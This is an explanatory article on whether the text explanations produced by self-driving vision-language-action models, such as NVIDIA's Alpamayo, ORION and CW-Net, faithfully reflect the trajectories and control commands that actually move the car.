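# Can a self-driving car's stated reasons be trusted? Language explanations and control outputs of driving models

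## What does a self-driving model produce when it drives and explains itself?

A driving model is a computer system trained to turn camera images and other inputs into a planned motion for a car. Some also generate text that gives a reason for the motion. Their developers, including the chip maker NVIDIA and university groups, commonly present this text as an explanation of the driving. To judge it as an explanation, readers need to know what the model outputs and what happens to that output before the car slows or turns.

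Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a marked crossing 30 metres ahead. The car's cameras record the scene, and a fraction of a second later the model outputs a sentence. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example: "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". The model also outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions (waypoints) for the car to reach over the next few seconds. A separate controller converts the waypoints into control commands, which are values for steering, throttle and brake. The trajectory is the model's actual driving output, but a passenger would notice only the sentence and the braking.

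### Modular and end-to-end driving

For a long time, engineers split driving among separate programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual chain. A perception module finds a pedestrian and estimates her position and speed, a prediction module forecasts where she will walk, a planning module draws a safe path, and a control layer works the pedals and the wheel. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes a longer chain, with around thirty modules, in Stanley, a research car from 2005.

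An engineer who wants to know why such a car braked can open the records between the modules and check whether the perception module detected a pedestrian and what position the prediction module gave for her. But each module passes on only the kinds of information its designers thought to include. If a ball rolls onto the road, the car can treat it as a ball only if somebody put balls on the list of detectable objects. Errors in one module also affect the modules that use its output.

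An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one learned system, which its developers train for the final driving output. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that the name is slightly misleading, because many of these systems still compute a map of occupied space or a list of road users before producing a plan. But training now shapes those intermediate results to serve the plan. They add that when such a tightly joined system fails, the faulty part can be harder to find than in a modular one. Generated text looks like a way to get a readable record back.

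### From camera frames to a sentence and a trajectory

The text comes from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and words and generates words. It works on tokens, each of which stands for a word, part of a word or a patch of an image. It generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) turns one camera image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, and a car may carry six to ten cameras.

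Besides images, the model usually receives the ego history, which is the car's own recent positions and speeds, and sometimes an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction".

A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds an action to the output. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is all the inputs, F is the vision-language model, H is the "action head" that produces the action, and a is the action. The action can be waypoints, a speed and curvature profile, direct pedal and steering values, or words. Designs also differ in whether the text is an intermediate step between image and trajectory or a separate output produced alongside the trajectory.

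Alpamayo-R1 takes in images and the car's past motion (ego history), then generates text, then a trajectory. Each item can depend on everything before it. In the pedestrian scene, the model has already written the sentence about the crosswalk when it works out the motion. Text that comes before the trajectory in this way is called reasoning text. The trajectory has 64 waypoints at ten per second, each with a position and a heading. NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds from input to plan in road tests.

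Reasoning text is driving's version of chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that language models generate before an answer. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that driving is very different because the answer is a path through space. They give the example of a rubbish bin and a stalled car, which are far apart in language but call for the same manoeuvre. Conversely, a sentence can name the right objects but be useless for steering if it puts the pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

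### From waypoints to the brake

Some models output the brake value directly, but Guan and colleagues note that most current research uses trajectories, because software can check a trajectory for collisions, road edges and comfort before the car moves. A steering angle alone provides much less information for such a check.

Alpamayo-R1 computes the next speed as the current speed plus 0.1 seconds times the acceleration. If the plan slows the car by 2 m/s every second, the planned speed falls from 10 to 9.8 m/s in the first tenth of a second. After 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds, the planned positions are 4.75, 9.00 and 12.75 metres ahead of the starting point. If the car kept slowing at that rate, it would stop after five seconds and 25 metres, five metres short of the crossing.

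The controller now has to turn those positions into pedal values. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, set out a common method. First divide the distance between neighbouring waypoints by the time between them, then average the results:

- The gaps are 4.75, 4.25 and 3.75 metres, each covered in half a second.
- The matching speeds are 9.5, 8.5 and 7.5 m/s, so the target speed is 8.5 m/s.
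- The current speed is 10 m/s, so the car is 1.5 m/s too fast.

A PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller acts on that difference by adding three weighted terms: the current error, the error accumulated over recent moments, and the rate at which the error is changing. In *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (2024), the weights for speed are 5.0, 0.5 and 1.0, over a buffer of 40 frames. As a simplified example, if the controller used only the first term and each 1 m/s of excess speed added 0.2 to the brake value, where 1 is full braking, the brake command would be 0.3. If full braking slows the car by 7 m/s², this command would slow it by about 2.1 m/s², which is close to the plan.

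Steering works in much the same way. Chen and colleagues fit an arc through the waypoints and aim the car at a point on it. For example, a point 9 metres ahead and half a metre to the left gives a target angle of about 3 degrees.

A different controller would carry out the same plan differently. The one in *Learning by cheating* ignores negative throttle values and brakes only when the target speed is below 2 km/h. In the example the target is about 31 km/h, so the car would release the throttle and coast. The controller in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (2018) instead cuts the throttle and brakes fully once the system detects a hazard that requires a stop.

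Some controllers even start movements that the driving model didn't plan. In *TransFuser* (2022), a driving model without text output, a hand-written rule makes the car creep forward after it has stood still for 55 seconds by setting the target speed to 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds. An accurate explanation of that movement would have to mention the rule. A reason generated by the driving model can at best explain the trajectory, not what the controller adds afterwards.

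### Scoring a plan

The most common way to score a trajectory is to compare it with the one a human driver took in the same recorded scene. Average displacement error, or ADE, is the mean distance between matching waypoints. Say the human driver in the pedestrian scene braked a little later than the model's plan and also moved to the left:

| Time | Planned position (metres ahead, metres left) | Recorded position (metres ahead, metres left) | Distance apart |
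|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.75, 0 | 5.00, 0 | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 s | 9.00, 0 | 9.80, 0.60 | 1.00 m |
| 1.5 s | 12.75, 0 | 13.95, 1.60 | 2.00 m |

The three distances add up to 3.25 metres, so the ADE is about 1.08 metres. The final displacement error is the distance at the last waypoint, here 2 metres.

The plan scores worse even though both paths might have kept the pedestrian safe. Guan and colleagues raise this problem for displacement scores in general, since the recording shows what one driver did on one occasion, and other choices may also have been good. Manalu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing ADE between two trajectories from the same model, before and after they change an input or the text. A large value then means that the change moved the plan a long way, but it doesn't show whether the plan got better or worse.

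Scoring plans against recordings is called open-loop testing. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) explains that it takes few resources and needs no simulator, but the model's plans don't affect what happens next. If a plan drifts towards the kerb, the next recorded image still comes from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the next image comes from the car's new position.

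*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven driving methods and found no significant correlation between open-loop displacement error and closed-loop driving score in the CARLA simulator (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven methods are too few to rule out a link, but UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, and a driving score of only 38 out of 100, while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score, 66. The paper also cites an earlier result in which a small network matched the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset using only the car's speed and acceleration, without any images.

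NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, provides a better open-loop score. It checks a four-second plan from a recorded frame against rules about collisions, road edges and progress. Wang and colleagues found that its overall score tracked closed-loop driving much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. But the score can still miss a basic weakness. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on turns at junctions. Four had NAVSIM scores, and their plans there succeeded in 86 to 95 percent of turns. When all six drove by themselves in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 36 percent of turns on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent.

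Two of the six, Alpamayo 1.5 (a successor to Alpamayo-R1) and AutoVLA, are VLAs that can generate reasoning text. Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66 percent of turns in one simulator and 28 percent in another. AutoVLA, whose plans did well on NAVSIM, passed between 13 and 42 percent of turns.

Small errors caused many of the failures. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to a junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns that they had otherwise passed. These rates come from simulators, and most models did best in the simulator that their own developers had used, so the rates would probably differ elsewhere. But the gap between planning a turn and driving one is too wide for the choice of simulator alone to explain. The gap also matters for stated reasons, because an explanation that fits the plan on a recorded frame has been tested only in situations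 that a competent human driver created.

### How training shapes the two outputs

Part of the gap comes from how these models learn. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a network that already handles images and language and train it on many examples of the desired output. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that output more likely for the same input. When the examples are recorded human drives, this is called imitation learning. A known weakness is that human drivers seldom get into the awkward positions that a model's errors lead to, so the examples rarely show how to recover from them.

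Training examples for a VLA include text. For Alpamayo-R1, human annotators or a large language model wrote a reason for what a human driver did in a video clip, and the network learned to produce both the reason and the driver's trajectory. The reasons are therefore an observer's account of someone else's driving and do not describe anything that happened inside the network.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples to copy. The model generates an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The improvements depend on what the reward measures. Alpamayo-R1's rewards measured the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the trajectory, and the agreement between the two.

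### Two questions about one sentence

The sentence about the pedestrian states that somebody is entering the crossing, and the word "so" adds that this is why the car will slow down. We can therefore ask both whether the stated reason is right about the road and whether it is the reason the car acted.

A driving model's explanation can be right about the road but wrong about why the car braked, and the reverse can also happen. For example, a model may brake and say that it is stopping for a pedestrian. The pedestrian may be there, but if the car was already slowing and the model simply continued the pattern in its ego history (the record of the car's own recent motion), the pedestrian did not cause the braking. Alternatively, the "pedestrian" may be a signpost. If the trajectory depended on the mistaken detection, the explanation is false about the road but gives the true cause of the braking,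 which an engineer looking for the fault would need. Researchers would call the first explanation plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, and the second faithful, meaning true of the process that produced the action.

Manalu and colleagues observe that the usual evaluations compare the text with a reference answer and the trajectory with a recorded drive, so high scores on both don't show whether the two are linked. Video from the car can show whether a pedestrian was there. To test whether she was the cause, someone has to remove her from the images or rewrite the sentence, keep everything else the same, and see whether the trajectory changes.

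## How are the words connected to the steering?

Some driving models use their written explanation when they compute the trajectory, so changing the explanation can change the trajectory. In others, a separate network generates the text, and deleting it would leave the trajectory unchanged. Both kinds of car could display the same sentence about a pedestrian, so a reader needs to know how the model is designed before asking whether the sentence explains why the car acted as it did.

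Manalu and colleagues use a notation that makes the designs easy to compare. In it, x again stands for all the inputs and a for the action, here the trajectory, while c stands for the reasoning text. The designs differ in which of these the model computes from which:

| Design | What the system computes from what | Could an edit to the text change the trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate explainer | a from x; c from x and the controller's internal values | No |
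| One token stream, text first | c from x; a from x and c | Yes |
| Planning token | a vector h from x and c; a from h | Only if h changes |
| Reasoning used only in training | a from x | No text exists while the car drives |
| Concept layer | concept labels from x; a from the labels | Yes |

A "yes" means only that the text can affect the steering. A network that receives both x and c can learn to give c almost no weight, because the camera frames already show the pedestrian that the sentence mentions. Experiments are needed to determine how much a particular model uses its text.

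Tang and colleagues use another scheme, sorting 130 driving methods by whether the intermediate step takes the form of language, images, hidden vectors or outside tools. This helps developers choose a form, but it can obscure how the words are connected to the steering. For example, they class the model ORION under language, although its planner receives a vector, not words.

### A second network beside the controller

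*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system with a separate explainer. One neural network, the controller, produces the driving output, and a second network turns the video into a sentence. Both use attention, a set of weights that determine how much each region of the image contributes to the result.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of text. A rationalization is based only on the controller's output. If the car slowed, for example, the second network generates a sentence that fits slowing down. An introspective explanation also depends on what happened inside the controller.

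*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes two ways Kim and colleagues linked the explainer's attention weights to the controller's to get introspective explanations. Under strong alignment, the explainer uses the controller's weights. Under weak alignment, it computes its own, and training penalises any difference from the controller's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the controller gives region i the weight p_i and the explainer gives it q_i, the divergence is the sum over all regions of p_i × ln(p_i / q_i), which is zero when the two sets match.

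Suppose the controller puts 0.7 of its weight on the pedestrian, 0.2 on a parked van and 0.1 on the rest of the street. If the explainer swaps the first two values, the divergence is 0.63. If it uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.03. Training reduces this divergence, so the explainer is less likely to write about the van when the controller mostly used the part of the image showing the pedestrian.

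The shared attention weights are a real link between text and driving, which a rationalization lacks. But they only identify places in the image. The controller might respond to the painted stripes of a crossing while the explainer, with the same weights, produces a sentence about the person standing on them. Kim and colleagues are careful to say that attention identifies regions that "potentially influence" the controller's output.

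The link also runs in only one direction, from the controller to the text. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, describes the alignment as a way to create a dependency between the controller and the explanations, but the controller never receives the text.

### Who wrote the reasons

An explainer learns from example sentences. Kim and colleagues collected theirs in BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a dataset that later researchers have used widely. Its videos are dashcam recordings of about 40 seconds each, from cars driven by people. According to *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language in these explanations, the sentences came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers had passed a qualifying test and wrote from the viewpoint of a driving instructor.

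*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) reports that the dataset has 6,984 videos and more than 77 hours of driving, with an average of 3.8 actions per video. For each action, the annotator wrote what the car did and why in separate boxes. The training descriptions use 906 different words, and the explanations use 1,668.

Annotators wrote the explanations in BDD-X from video, without input from the drivers. Suppose a driver slowed down because a passenger asked to get out, just as a pedestrian reached the kerb. The annotator would see the car slowing and the pedestrian, and type "because a pedestrian is about to cross", and nothing in the video could correct the mistake. A network trained on thousands of such clips learns which reason an onlooker would give for a manoeuvre in a scene. Often that will also be the driver's reason, since most people brake for pedestrians.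 But even a perfect score on BDD-X would show only that the network writes explanations like the annotators do.

Annotators can also replay a clip. Someone who has watched the pedestrian step out may say the car braked because of her, even if the braking began a second earlier, when the driver could not have known and a camera could not have shown what she would do.

Later datasets changed what the annotators wrote or who supplied the reasons. According to the systematic review, BDD-OIA took complicated scenes from BDD-X and added explanations focused on the objects that influenced the decision, though people still judged from the video which objects those were. The Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) project instead recorded drivers in London commenting aloud on their own driving. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* reports 9.5 hours of these recordings, in 491 sequences. The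 annotators combined the driver's commentary with their own judgement and used a vocabulary of only 34 words.

Live commentary can include things that an onlooker would miss, such as the passenger's request. The British company Wayve also used live commentary for LINGO-1, a system it announced in September 2023 (Smyth, 2023, *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 that explains its decision making*). The drivers followed set protocols to keep their comments uniform, according to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*. Wayve then combined its driving software with a large language model, which learned to produce a similar commentary.

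Wayve said that LINGO-1 "explains the reasoning behind driving actions". Wayve is the only source for that claim, and the training data alone can't support it. The drivers in that data were explaining their own driving, so a language model that has learned from them can comment fluently on a merging car whether or not the driving software responded to that car.

The newest datasets have a similar aim. In September 2026, Motional (2026), a US robotaxi company, released nuReasoning, a dataset of rare and difficult scenes designed to teach vehicles "human-like reasoning". Human-like reasons may well improve driving, but, like the BDD-X sentences, they describe a person's thinking.

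### Words and numbers in one stream

When a separate model writes the explanations, they have no influence on the driving. The simplest way to let them influence it is to have one model generate the words and the motion in a single sequence.

*DriveGPT4* (2023) does this with an ordinary language model, LLaMA 2. The system takes a fixed number of frames from a video, and an image encoder turns each frame into 257 vectors, one for the whole picture and 256 for its patches. A further step converts these vectors into tokens that LLaMA 2 can accept alongside words. LLaMA 2 then generates new tokens, which a single decoder turns into text. That text includes the control signals, written as numbers in a fixed format.

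So the model writes a speed as a short piece of text. If the sentence about the pedestrian comes earlier in the sequence, every digit of the speed can depend on it. If the speed comes first, the sentence can depend on the speed, but not the reverse. Either order could produce the same sentence and the same number, and a reader who sees only the finished text can't tell which the model generated first.

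A drawback of writing numbers as text is that standard language training checks whether each token is right but doesn't measure how far off it is. If the correct speed is 8.5 m/s, 7.5 and 1.5 each have one wrong digit, but only 1.5 would nearly stop the car.

EMMA, a research model that Waymo presented in October 2024, also writes future positions as text coordinates. Tang and colleagues group it with models that describe the scene, the critical objects and the decision in words before producing an action or an explanation. When the text comes before the coordinates, it can affect them.

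AutoVLA also uses a single sequence, but it doesn't write the waypoints as digits. Manalu and colleagues describe it as joining Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model, to a codebook of physical action tokens, which is a fixed list where each entry stands for a piece of movement instead of a piece of a word. AutoVLA first generates a structured chain of reasoning, then a series of action tokens that give the waypoints.

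The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product of steps:

p(a | c, x) = p(a₁ | c, x) × p(a₂ | a₁, c, x) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, c, x) × …

Here a₁, a₂, ... are the action tokens in order. The text c appears in every factor, so changing a sentence could change any part of the path. But x also appears in every factor, and every factor after the first also contains the earlier action tokens. A car that has begun to slow usually keeps slowing for a moment, and a network can predict that from a₁ without the text. The formula is therefore consistent with the text having a large effect on the car's path or almost none.

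Some research systems rely more on the text to produce the driving command. Tang and colleagues describe one by Azarafza and colleagues (2024), in which a language model receives a list of detected objects and signals about the vehicle's state. It then uses explicit steps of arithmetic and common sense to reach a speed and a brake command for a car in the CARLA simulator. An engineer can check each step against the command. As in a modular car, however, the reasoning cannot account for an object missing from the list.

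### A planner that takes in a vector

Other designs use a dedicated planner to produce the trajectory. In ORION, a first module condenses recent input from several cameras. A language model then answers a series of questions about the scene and finally explains the action it recommends. A separate network, called a generative planner, then produces the trajectory.

This planner receives the vector of a planning token, a special token that the developers added to the language model for this purpose. As Manalu and colleagues point out, it does not receive the words. Each token in a language model has a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer updates using the tokens that came before. By the last layer, the planning token's vector can contain information from the camera images and from the text the model has just written. The text can therefore affect the trajectory, but only through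 this vector.

Nobody can read the vector as a sentence, but researchers can test how useful it is for planning. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) took the vector at successive depths of a driving VLA with a planning token, passed it to the unchanged planner and measured the error of the resulting trajectory. Half of the total fall in error had happened by hidden state 15 in four of five kinds of driving situation, and by hidden state 17 in the fifth, giving way. The error then spiked at states 29 to 31 before reaching its lowest point at the final state.

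The pattern was much the same across merging, giving way and the other situations, which suggests that the planner depends on a format that forms deep in the network. The curve can't show how much of the useful information came from the words and how much came directly from the images. Separating the two requires changing only the words.

Driving scores also don't show how much a model's steering depends on its text. Tang and colleagues list ORION with a success rate of 54.62 percent and a driving score of 77.74 in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in simulation. A model could reach those figures whether its steering depended on the text entirely or not at all.

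A planner can also use features from the vision-language model without receiving any of the generated text. The text and the trajectory then have a common cause. For example, a pedestrian in the images can lead to both a sentence about her and a braking trajectory. The two outputs would usually agree, but the trajectory would be the same if an engineer removed the text generator. Tang and colleagues describe the core risk of descriptive reasoning as text that can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action.

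Descriptions of such systems often leave it unclear how the words are connected to the steering. *GridDriver* (2026), for example, presents a model that "jointly predicts" trajectories, driving indicators and explanations from a bird's-eye view of the scene. "Jointly" could mean that one output feeds another or that they all come from the same features. Interventions on the language were needed to show that the words had some influence on the model's plans. The paper also reports remaining problems with visual grounding and with the consistency of the reasoning.

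### Reasoning that disappears before the drive

Generating a sentence takes time, and a car at 10 m/s covers a metre every tenth of a second, so many developers want the benefit of reasoning without the delay. Tang and colleagues describe systems that learn from written reasoning during training and then drive using shorter text, hidden vectors or no intermediate step. They suggest that text may be most useful as an aid during training.

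OneVL (2026) replaces the written chain of reasoning with six latent positions, four for visual information and two for language. A latent position is a place in the token sequence that holds a vector instead of a word. On the NAVSIM benchmark, OneVL scored 88.84 and took 4.46 seconds, while a comparison model that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. The scores are close, but OneVL took about a third less time. Both times come from a research set-up and are far too long for a car in traffic, which would travel about 45 metres in 4.46 seconds at 10 m/s.

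A model of this kind may have learned a lot from written reasons and may plan better as a result, but it doesn't write a reason before it brakes. If a passenger later asks why the car stopped, another component has to turn the vectors or images into a sentence. That sentence may reflect the plan no more accurately than text from any other separate network.

AdaThinkDrive, another model in the survey, writes out its reasoning at some moments and skips it at others. If it skipped the reasoning just before a crash, the car's log would contain no stated reason to examine.

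The stated reasons can also come from a different model than the one driving the car. NVIDIA describes its Alpamayo models as "large-scale teachers" that developers use to fine-tune the software inside vehicles. A large model generates reasons and trajectories, and a smaller one learns from its output. The smaller model may brake at a crossing as the teacher does but rely on different cues, such as the brake lights of the car in front. The teacher's sentence about a pedestrian would then explain the teacher's trajectory but not the car's.

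### Concepts that the planner has to use

Researchers at MIT and Motional took the opposite approach and forced the planner to use the explanation. They published their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* in September 2026. It outputs labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist" rather than free sentences, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

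CW-Net sits inside an existing planner, which works by choosing among candidates:

1. The planner generates 146 possible trajectories. A hand-designed generator supplies 143 of them, and a network for predicting the motion of road users supplies the other three.
2. An encoder turns each candidate, together with the scene, into a vector.
3. CW-Net's classifier converts each vector into values for a short list of concepts, eight in one version and ten in another.
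4. A scoring network ranks the candidates using those concept values, and the ranking decides the trajectory.

In the original planner, the scoring network worked directly on the vectors from step 2, and nobody could say what it was responding to. The researchers left the generators and encoder unchanged and trained only the classifier and a new scoring network. The training penalty was split equally between wrong concept labels and failures to pick the trajectory the original planner would have picked. In simulation, the new version matched human driving almost exactly as well as the old one.

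Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, says the explanations are "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. Tomov is a Motional engineer and a senior author on the *Nature* paper, so this is the developers' own account, but the architecture supports it. Changing the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" would change the scores, and a large enough change would make the car choose another path.

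The team also built a simpler version in which the classifier ran alongside the unmodified planner and had no part in the ranking. A driver could see the same kind of labels on the same kind of display, even though the labels had no effect on the car's motion. The team acknowledged that this version might be less faithful.

A label can influence the plan without accurately describing what the classifier detected. On held-out data, the classifier's average precision was 0.23, so when it reported a concept, the concept was present less than a quarter of the time. Its average recall was 0.77, so it caught most of the real cases but raised many false alarms. It was close to useless for cyclists. The value labeled "approaching stopped vehicle" does change the scores, but it may respond to many things besides stopped vehicles. Training may encourage this, because the classifier also has to help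 reproduce the old planner's choices and could learn to encode other useful information in the same value.

One of the team's road tests resembles the case of the model that mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian. Tomov describes how the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, which the safety driver assumed was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that was not there, and this false label led the engineers to the fault.

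The tests used an experimental planner with known gaps, and the evidence comes from a handful of situations. The two accounts differ on where the car drove. MIT AeroAstro says the vehicle tests took place on a private track and an online study used situations recorded in Las Vegas. Tomov says the team collected data with the vehicle on the track and on public roads around Las Vegas.

CW-Net links its words firmly to the steering by limiting them to ten labels, which gives up most of the appeal of using language. The labels can't express that a pedestrian is looking at her phone or that a van hides the far side of the crossing. A language model can describe such details, but nothing forces its planner to use the description.

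### Language in cars on public roads

It is hard to tell which cars generate stated reasons while they drive, because most of the available statements come from the companies. In April 2024, Wayve announced LINGO-2, a successor to LINGO-1. Wayve says the model produces both a commentary and a trajectory, and that it tested the model on public roads. If so, the test car generated explanations as it drove, but Wayve's announcement is not independent evidence that the commentary affects the driving.

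*GridDriver* ran in real time on board a research vehicle, so the computation can fit in a car, but the test was only open-loop.

NVIDIA says that Alpamayo explains driving decisions "to developers", and its description of the models as teachers fits use in the laboratory better than use in a production car. None of these statements identifies a car on sale that generates a reason before it acts. A production car might well show its passengers a written explanation, but without documents from the manufacturer they could not know whether the planner used it or a separate program wrote it for the screen.

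### When the car departs from the plan

Besides the controller, many cars have a safety layer between the plan and the car's motion. This separate software can override the plan if a collision seems close.

The MIT and Motional team found such a case in a car that stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The safety driver concluded that the planner had detected the cyclist and decided to stop, but CW-Net's labels contradicted this. According to MIT AeroAstro, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped because its emergency braking took over at close range. Tomov adds that the vehicle as a whole detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not basing its decisions on that detection.

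That car could have either of two text explainers. One accurately reports the plan as "continuing ahead, no cyclist detected", which passengers would find absurd because the car has just stopped in front of a cyclist. The other, trained on onlookers' descriptions, produces "stopping for the cyclist". This sounds right and fits the motion, but it hides the fact that the plan would have made the car hit someone. The safety driver began to take more care near cyclists after learning what had really happened, and the more believable explanation would have removed the reason to do so.

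Even when the plan is sound, the explanation can fail to match what the car does. In the pedestrian scene, suppose the model plans to slow the car by 2 m/s every second and truthfully gives the pedestrian as the reason. A van then pulls out from a side street, and the emergency system brakes at 7 m/s², stopping the car in about 7 metres instead of 25. The model's sentence still explains the gentle braking it planned, but not the emergency stop, because the van played no part in the model's reasoning and a different program issued the command.

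To tell whether the car followed the driving model's plan or the safety layer overrode it, an engineer needs three records with matching timestamps: the model's trajectory, the controller's command, and any command the safety layer substituted. If the car followed the plan, the stated reason may have caused the motion. If the safety layer overrode the plan, the explanation has to come from that layer's log.

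## How does NVIDIA's Alpamayo produce a reason and a trajectory?

Alpamayo is a family of VLAs that generate a reason, then a trajectory. NVIDIA publishes the models' weights (the numbers adjusted in training), so outsiders can run the models and change their inputs. Most independent tests of stated reasons in driving therefore use an Alpamayo model. To interpret those tests, readers need to know how the text can affect the trajectory and which version each test used.

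On its developer page, NVIDIA says that Alpamayo's reasoning traces "explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions". When NVIDIA (2026) announced the model family in January, it described the traces as "showing the logic behind each decision". Both are claims about causes, and they hold only if the reason in the text helped to produce the trajectory, which the design allows but doesn't guarantee.

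### From camera frames to a short text

The research model in *Alpamayo-R1* received two seconds of video from two front-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. The recording cars had seven cameras, but the experiments focused on these two. A cyclist who approached from behind and never entered the front view could not have affected the trajectory or the text.

An image encoder produces one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 448 by 280 pixels has 16 columns and 10 rows of these squares, which gives the 160 tokens mentioned earlier. These tokens and the ego history go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and the physical world.

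Cosmos-Reason then generates what NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. This short text, about 40 tokens in NVIDIA's timing test, names a manoeuvre and the things in the scene that supposedly led to it. One example includes the words "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", where "ego" means the car itself.

### How the trajectory network uses the text

A second, smaller network, the action expert, produces the trajectory. It uses vectors that the language model stored while processing the images, the ego history and the text. It doesn't receive the finished sentence as words.

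For every token, each layer of a language model computes a vector called a key and another called a value, and keeps both in memory. When the action expert works on part of the trajectory, it computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with each stored key. The closer the match, the higher the score s. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens j

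It then adds up the stored values, weighted by those proportions. Researchers call this cross-attention when the queries come from one network and the keys and values from another.

Suppose there were only three stored tokens: an image square that shows the pedestrian with a score of 2, the word "pedestrian" with a score of 1, and a square of empty road with a score of 0. Their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The action expert would get most of its information from the image of the pedestrian and some from the word. With other scores, the word could supply most of the information or almost none.

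The action expert can therefore always use the images without relying on the text. The stored vectors for the word "pedestrian" also contain more information than the word itself, because the language model computed them from the images and the earlier text. The same sentence generated on two different streets would produce different vectors, and the action expert could respond to that difference even though the words are identical.

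### Turning random numbers into a plan

The action expert uses flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion models that generate images. It starts with random values for 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, one pair for each tenth of a second, and changes them in small steps until they form a plausible plan. Equations of motion then convert the plan into positions and headings.

During training, the system mixes a recorded value a with random noise ε. The mixture at stage t is a_t = t × a + (1 − t) × ε, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded value). The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded value.

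For example, if the recorded acceleration is −2 m/s² and the random value is 1, the mixture halfway between them is −0.5 and the direction to learn is −3. To generate a plan, the trained network starts from noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the direction it predicts. If it started at 1 and predicted −3 every time, the value would fall by 0.3 per step and reach −2. In practice, the network makes a new prediction at every step, using the stored vectors, and updates all 128 numbers together.

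Different random numbers can lead to different trajectories from the same images and sentence. This helps when a car could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. But if testers edit the sentence and also let the random numbers change, they can't tell whether the edit caused a new trajectory.

In training, the language model also learns to predict trajectories by generating 128 trajectory tokens after the text, two for each waypoint. NVIDIA leaves these tokens out when the car drives, because generating them took 222 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, while the action expert took 8.75. The expert's plans are also smoother. 97 percent of the flow-matching plans stayed within comfortable acceleration, compared with 44 percent of the plans from a model that generated its trajectory as tokens.

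When NVIDIA trains the action expert, it stops corrections from flowing back into the language model. The expert learns to use whatever the language model has stored, but the expert's errors don't train the language model to write more useful text. That training signal comes through the trajectory tokens, so any agreement the language model learns between its text and those tokens must carry over to the action expert, a separate network, before it affects the car.

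### How annotators chose the causes

Alpamayo learns which reasons to give from its training text. NVIDIA's researchers found that earlier datasets often contained advice to be cautious that named no manoeuvre, or causes such as sunny weather that didn't explain the driving. Some also had the hindsight problem described above, because annotators had seen the whole clip. The researchers designed their own procedure to prevent this.

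It starts with a key moment. When a car yields to a pedestrian, this is half a second before the car begins to slow. The annotators then work in two stages:

1. They watch only the two seconds before the key moment and list things that might affect the driving, such as pedestrians, traffic lights and roadworks.
2. They watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's first decision from a fixed list, with seven options for speed and eight for position on the road. They can choose at most one of each. They then write a text that connects the decision to causes from the first stage, adding the route or traffic rules where these apply.

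Suppose the car in the pedestrian scene begins to brake at 12.0 seconds. The key moment is 11.5 seconds, and the annotator can cite only what was visible between 9.5 and 11.5 seconds. If the pedestrian stepped out at 11.8 seconds, the annotator can't cite her as a cause. The annotator also can't cite a school sign that the driver passed at 8 seconds, even if it was the real reason for slowing down. An annotator who finds no suitable cause can mark it as unobserved rather than invent one.

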